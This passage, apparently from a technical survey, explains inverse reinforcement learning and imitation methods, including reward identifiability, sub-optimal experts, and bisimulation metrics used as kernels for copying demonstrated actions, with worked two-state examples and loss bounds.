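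Maximum-entropy methods can involve a similar unstated choice. Cao and colleagues point out that many of these methods in effect treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator cares only about immediate rewards.

Observing a second demonstrator can pin V down. Suppose the second person has the same reward and the same η but ignores the future, so their discount factor is 0. In L neither action earns anything immediately, so this person tosses a coin. In R staying earns 1 more than going, so they leave 12% of the time. Setting the two people's reward formulas equal gives

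V(R) − V(L) = [A₂(L, stay) − A₁(L, stay)] / (γ₁ − γ₂) = [0 − (−0.5)] / 0.5 = 1,

which fixes the reward up to a constant. The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns maximum-entropy demonstrators, but the same algebra works here because both formulas have the same free term.

The method fails if the two environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping. If one can shape the reward in the first environment and shape it differently in the second, and end up with the same new reward in both, then no amount of data from the two will tell the new reward from the old one. (Adding a constant doesn't count.)

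Near-failures matter too. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the equations are. In the example, the learner divides by the difference between the discount factors, so an error of 0.1 in the difference between the advantages becomes an error of 0.2 in V(R) − V(L) when the factors are 0.5 and 0, and an error of 10 when they are 0.5 and 0.49.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the discount factors and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that under any of the standard models, a learner with the wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to find the right optimal policy, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities.

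Suppose the learner thinks the discount factor is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and picks V(L) = 0 and V(R) = 3. The formula gives these rewards:

| State | Action | Inferred reward | Best action if γ = 0.9 | Best action if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | −0.5 | | yes |
| L | go | −2.7 | yes | |
| R | stay | 0.3 | yes | |
| R | go | 1.5 | | yes |

With the believed discount factor, the reward reproduces the demonstrator's best actions. With the true one, it reverses both of them.

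The theorem concerns only what can be guaranteed, so the outcome can be better than this. If the learner also knows that "go" earns nothing in either state, then with the same mistake about the discount factor it infers rewards of 0.21 for staying in L and 0.79 for staying in R. The true values are 0 and 1, but the best policy is still correct. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the environment to have small effects on the learned policies, but they didn't prove it.

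### Experts of known quality

A learner also doesn't need a noise model if it knows how good its demonstrators are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a learner that watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. For each weaker expert i, the learner knows a bound ξ_i on how far the expert's value can fall below the optimum from any starting state.

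The optimal expert gives the familiar solution, in which the reward is a shaping term plus advantages. The advantages of actions this expert never takes are unknown, but they are at most zero. Each weaker expert limits how negative these advantages can be, because the discounted sum of the losses from that expert's mistakes, weighted by how often the expert makes them, must not exceed ξ_i.

In the two-state world, a perfect demonstrator shows only that staying in L is no better than going. Poiani and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.5 the advantage of staying in L, whose true value is −0.5, could be anywhere from −1 to 0. An amateur who always stays, whichever state they are in, and whose loss is known to be at most 1.2, narrows this range. Starting in L, the amateur repeats the mistake forever, so their total loss is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times the loss from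 making it once. The loss from one such mistake is therefore at most 0.6, and the advantage must lie between −0.6 and 0.

The amateur never leaves R, so they provide no information about leaving it. The new constraint also does not exclude the all-zero reward, under which the amateur loses nothing. Weaker experts are most useful when they act very differently from the best one but still do almost as well.

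Learning from weaker experts can also require more data. The theory assumes that the learner can sample the environment and every expert's action in any state it chooses. Poiani and colleagues prove that, even then, the learner needs at least as many samples in the worst case as with the optimal expert alone, and can need many more if the weaker experts choose some actions only rarely. Sampling all states and actions equally often is close to optimal when every ξ_i is small compared with the lowest probability the weaker experts give to an action they use.

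The bounds may be hard to obtain because ξ_i is measured in units of the reward that the learner is trying to find. A racing team knows its drivers' lap times, but to turn them into bounds it would need to know how much a second matters compared with, say, the risk of a crash.

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, recover the reward without relying on the demonstrator's competence. An expert scores performances, good or bad, and each score approximates the performance's total discounted reward. The learner then finds the reward by linear regression. They define the reward in terms of state features, but the same regression works with one unknown for each state-action pair.

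In the two-state world, the scores of four long performances determine all four rewards exactly, including the part that depends on V, which could not be recovered from any single demonstrator's choices. Staying in L scores 0, staying in R scores 2, and going back and forth scores 0 from either starting state.

Errors now come from the judge's scores. If every score is within δ of the true value and the regression fits every score to within ε, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 2(δ + ε), provided the scored performances are varied enough to cover what both policies do. Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task with 1,350 states taken from a satellite image. After nine random performances, with scores off by as much as 100%, the learned policy was almost 0.8 times as good as the best one. A program generated the scores by adding random noise to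 the true totals, so the test didn't measure how well people can score performances.

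## Copying actions with a distance between states

In the second 2010 paper, Melo and Lopes treat learning from demonstration as classification, without inferring a reward. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for some MDP and build that MDP's structure into a distance between states. A kernel, which scores how similar two inputs are, then uses this distance to spread action labels from demonstrated states to other states.

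Melo and Lopes report that the method generalises about as well as IRL "at a much lower online computational cost", and better than supervised methods that ignore the MDP. Their abstract refers to "MDP metrics" without naming one. The best known is the bisimulation metric, introduced by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup in 2004, which illustrates both how such a method can work and its difficulties.

### The bisimulation metric

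Two states are close under this metric if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar next states:

d(x,y) = max_a [ |r(x,a) − r(y,a)| + γ W_d(P(· | x,a), P(· | y,a)) ].

W_d is the transport distance between the two distributions of next states. Moving probability between states can turn one distribution into the other, and W_d is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance it moves. If each action always leads to a single next state, W_d is the distance between those two states.

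The distance d appears on both sides of the equation. To solve it, one can start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to the only solution.

Take γ = 0.5 and two states that nobody can leave, G with a reward of 1 per step and T with a reward of 0. From states u and v, action a leads to G and action b leads to T. From state w it is the other way round. None of these moves earns anything. Then

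d(G,T) = 1 + 0.5 d(G,T) = 2,

d(u,v) = 0,

d(u,w) = 0 + 0.5 d(G,T) = 1.

A label at u therefore carries over fully to v, even if v is far from u on the map and w is next to u.

The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. *MICo* (2021) gives this as the reason the metric matters in reinforcement learning. G and T are worth 2 and 0, and the distance between them is exactly 2. But u and w are both worth 1 and still lie 1 apart, because a person has to press different buttons in them. Keeping such states apart is useful for copying actions.

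Taylor, Precup and Panangaden proposed a variant that matches each action in one state with the most similar action in the other, whatever the actions are called. It puts u and w at distance 0, so one demonstration at u can also cover w. In w, the learner must then take the matching action, b, because pressing a there leads to T. A classifier that copies labels would get this wrong, so it would need a kernel that compares state-action pairs.

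### From a distance to a classifier

A common way to turn a distance into a kernel is

k(x,y) = exp(−d(x,y)/σ),

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. In the simplest classifier, every demonstrated state votes for its action with weight k. Suppose the demonstrator took a in u and b in w, and σ = 0.5. In v, action a gets a weight of 1 and b gets e^(−2), or 0.14, so a wins with 88% of the vote. Now suppose v is three steps from u on the map and one step from w. With map distance in the same kernel, b wins with 98%, and the learner ends up in T.

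If σ is very small, the learner copies the action from the nearest demonstrated state. If σ is very large, all demonstrated states count equally, so the learner does the same thing everywhere.

Some classifiers, including support vector machines, normally need a positive definite kernel, meaning one whose scores can be written as inner products of vectors. The exponential of an arbitrary distance may not be positive definite. Kastner (2022) modified the bisimulation metric so that its repeated calculation uses positive definite kernels instead of distances. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) develops this approach and uses the resulting metric to bound differences in value.

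Melo and Lopes later noted in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the 2010 method also involved active learning, in which the learner chooses the states it asks the demonstrator about. A distance between states helps it choose. If the only label is at u, asking about v teaches the learner nothing, while asking about w gives it a label it could not have inferred by copying.

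### The missing reward

The bisimulation metric depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't have. Leaving out the reward term makes all states look identical. The equation for G and T becomes d(G,T) = 0.5 d(G,T), whose only solution is zero. The distance is also zero for every other pair of states in every MDP, since the largest distance can be no more than γ times itself.

A method of this kind therefore needs something in place of the reward. The 2010 abstract requires only "an adequate state-space metric" and doesn't specify a substitute for the reward, so it leaves open how much the learner must know about the task in advance.

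The learner may not have to know much about the rewards. The metric uses only the sizes of reward differences, so reversing the sign of every reward leaves all distances unchanged. A learner that knows G and T differ by 1, but not which is better, gets exactly the distances above, and it can learn which way to go from the demonstrator's choice of a in u. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter much either, because a σ ten times as large can offset multiplying them all by ten.

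Reward shaping changes the distance between states, although it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the learner uses the advantages as the reward, every action in G and T earns zero and d(G,T) falls from 2 to 0. The distance between u and w is still 1, because a is best in one and has an advantage of −1 in the other. The new distance ignores the values of states and compares only the advantages of actions, which suits copying better. But the learner would need to know the advantages in states without a demonstration, which are what it is trying to work out.

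The learner can also do without a reward by treating any two different states as if their rewards differed by 1. This gives d(u,v) = 1 and d(u,w) = 2, so v is still closer. But suppose action a leads from v to a second goal, G′, which is as good as G. With the true reward, d(u,v) is still 0. With the substitute, G and G′ are 2 apart, so d(u,v) rises to 2 and the learner can no longer tell that v is a better match than w. The substitute therefore lets the learner recognise actions that lead to the same state, but not actions that lead to different states of equal worth.

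A person can also supply the similarities directly. *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies* (2012) represents domain knowledge as a kernel or weighted graph that loosely indicates which states should have similar optimal actions. The learner gives a low probability to policies that disagree with this knowledge. This avoids the problem of the missing reward, but someone has to know enough about the task to specify the kernel or graph.

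The choice of substitute also determines how much computation the method needs. If the substitute is the same for every task, the learner can compute the distances once, before it sees any demonstration, and then only has to count votes. If the learner has to infer a reward from each demonstration, it has to do IRL and then recompute the distances as well. The claim that the method needs little *online* computation makes most sense in the first case. The reduction could be large, since Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, for example, has to sample extensively from the possible rewards.

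### How much copying can lose

Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used such metrics to decide which actions to carry over from a small, solved task to a large one, and gave guarantees on the quality of the resulting policy. A bound on the loss from copying follows in two steps. Suppose a is the best action in x and the learner copies it to y. Optimal values differ by at most the distance, so

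V(y) ≤ V(x) + d(x,y).

The metric also compares what a does in the two states, so

Q(y,a) ≥ Q(x,a) − d(x,y) = V(x) − d(x,y).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(y) − Q(y,a) ≤ 2 d(x,y).

If every state is within ε of a demonstrated one, a learner that copies the action from the nearest demonstrated state loses at most 2ε at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

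Copying a from u to v has a bound of 0 and loses nothing. Copying it from u to w has a bound of 2 and actually loses 1. But the metric can greatly overestimate the possible loss. Let z be a state from which both actions lead to G. Copying a from u to z is harmless, but b leads to T from u and to G from z, so d(u,z) = 1. So z is as far from u as w is, even though a is optimal in z and the worst choice in w. Castro and Precup call this the metric's "pessimism" and designed variants to reduce it, which improved the transfer. They also found that transferring routines of several steps worked better than transferring single actions alone.

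Comparing states only on the demonstrated action would fix this example, since it puts z at distance 0 from u and w at distance 1. But the guarantee would no longer hold, because if b led from z to somewhere better than G, z would still be at distance 0, and copying a would lose value.

The bound also assumes that the distance is at least as large as the one the true reward would give. The substitute that treats all states as different meets this condition if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But its distances between different states are never below 1, so the bound is never below 2. With γ = 0.5, no policy could lose more than 2, so the bound adds no information.

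The bound also assumes that the copied action was right. If the demonstrator presses b in u by mistake, and the record contains no other action for u, the learner copies the mistake to v with full confidence. Noise can help a learner designed to recover the reward, but it doesn't help this one.

### Knowing the whole environment

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) object in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* that Melo and Lopes's approach requires computing the metric, and therefore knowing all of the environment's dynamics.

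Ferns and Precup (2014) proved that a bisimulation metric is the optimal value function of two suitably linked copies of the MDP. In the example, one copy starts in u and the other in w, and someone presses the same button in both to make the rewards differ as much as possible. After one step the copies are in G and T, where the rewards differ by 1 forever, giving a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Computing the metric is therefore a planning problem over pairs of states. A task with 1,000 states has 499,500 pairs, and when outcomes are random, each round of the calculation requires solving a transport problem for every pair and action.

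*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov decision processes* (2019) says these metrics had been impractical for large problems and unusable for continuous ones because they required listing every state. A method that needs little computation online may therefore need a lot offline, which is worthwhile only if the learner uses the same distances for many tasks or has plenty of time beforehand.

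Sampling can reduce that computation. Kastner analysed the MICo distance, a relaxed version of the metric that a learner can estimate from sampled transitions. It compares the rewards and next states that two states produce under a given policy, so it isn't a straightforward replacement here. Under the demonstrator's policy, u and w both lead to G and their MICo distance is 0, but the demonstrator presses a different button in each. A learner that used this distance to copy the action from u to w would press a in w and end up in T.

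Piot and colleagues use sampled transitions in another way. Their method, RCAL, trains a classifier to give the demonstrated action a higher score q than the others. It adds a penalty equal to a constant times the average, over recorded moves from x to y with action a, of

|q(x,a) − γ max_b q(y,b)|.

This is the size of the reward in the inverse Bellman equation, with the observed next state in place of the average over possible ones. The penalty favours scores that a sparse reward could explain. If the demonstrator goes to G from several states, the penalty is smaller for one reward at G than for a separate reward for each move. The score for G then rises. So does the score for pressing a in v, even if the demonstrator never visited v, provided the learner has a record of where a leads from there.

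RCAL needs neither a metric nor repeated planning, and it can run on the demonstration alone. However, it assumes that the reward is sparse, and its optimisation may stop at a suboptimal solution.

### Classification and IRL on random tasks

A better classifier could gain more where a plain one does badly. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) compared plain classification with two IRL methods, in theory and on random MDPs.

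They first bounded the loss from copying with any classifier. If ε is the share of the demonstrator's choices that the classifier gets wrong and R is the largest absolute reward, the average loss in value is at most

2CRε/(1 − γ)².

C equals 1 if the demonstrated states follow the demonstrator's long-run distribution. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a mistake can affect all later rewards, and the other because the learner can make a mistake at every step.

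The bound for SCIRL, one of the IRL methods, has a similar term plus another for errors in estimating the demonstrator's behaviour. Piot and colleagues took this to suggest that estimating a reward only adds errors. The comparison is loose, however, because the SCIRL bound applies to loss under the inferred reward and the classification bound to loss under the true one. Both bounds can also be weak. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in Piot and colleagues' experiments, the classification bound is 20,000Rε. No two policies can differ by more than 200R, so the bound is informative only when the classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time.

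For the first experiment, they generated 100 MDPs with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. They computed an optimal policy for each MDP and recorded a single run of 50 to 500 steps, repeating this 100 times per MDP and length. The second IRL method, Relative Entropy, also received 50 short runs of random behaviour. After inferring a reward, both IRL methods planned with full knowledge of the dynamics, which the classifier did not have.

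Classification performed quite well when each state-action pair had its own random reward, drawn from a normal distribution. It performed poorly when the reward was sparse or depended only on the state, and IRL could do much better in those cases. Piot and colleagues explain that a very informative reward makes the distant future less important, so the learner gains less from planning.

These results neither confirm nor refute Melo and Lopes's claim, because no method in the comparison used an MDP metric. The plain classifier kept a separate score for every state and action, so nothing it learned in one state affected another. A metric is meant to let a classifier apply what it learns in one state to similar states, and the tests suggest this would be most useful when rewards are sparse. But random MDPs would be a hard test for a metric, because two randomly generated states rarely have similar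 transitions for every action, so few states would have a close neighbour to copy from.

Piot and colleagues then perturbed the dynamics, and the advantage of IRL became even clearer, although an inferred reward can also fail after such a change. A learner with a metric falls between plain copying and planning again. If the two buttons in v swap effects, recomputing the distances puts v at distance 0 from w instead of from u, and the learner correctly copies b. But if the buttons in u swap, u's old label is wrong, and recomputing the distances won't correct it.

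### Bisimulation metrics in recent research

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (2021) trains a neural network to estimate a bisimulation metric between state-action pairs from a fixed set of recorded experience. The learner then gets a bonus based on how close its actions are to recorded ones, which discourages it from relying on guesses about actions that nobody tried. The metric plays much the same role as in copying, but the records include rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner doesn't need a substitute for them.

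*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the metric to tasks instead of places. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that tracks progress through a sequence of events, and equivalent tasks are at distance 0. The learner can compute the metric while it trains a policy to maximise it, in effect looking for the events that best distinguish two tasks. Because the transitions are deterministic, there are no transport problems to solve. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the metric to states in different MDPs, the comparison Castro and Precup needed for transfer.

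*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) makes the metric differentiable, so that gradient methods can use it to fit the parameters of a Markov chain, a process with random transitions and no actions. The paper also reviews imitation methods based on transport distances. One of them, by Dadashi and colleagues (2021), uses the transport distance between the distributions of state-action pairs that the learner and the demonstrator visit. These methods match behaviour as a whole instead of copying labels from one state to another, but they still need a distance between individual states to calculate the transport distance. PW-DICE (2024) learns that distance between states by contrastive learning, which trains a program to tell related examples from unrelated ones.
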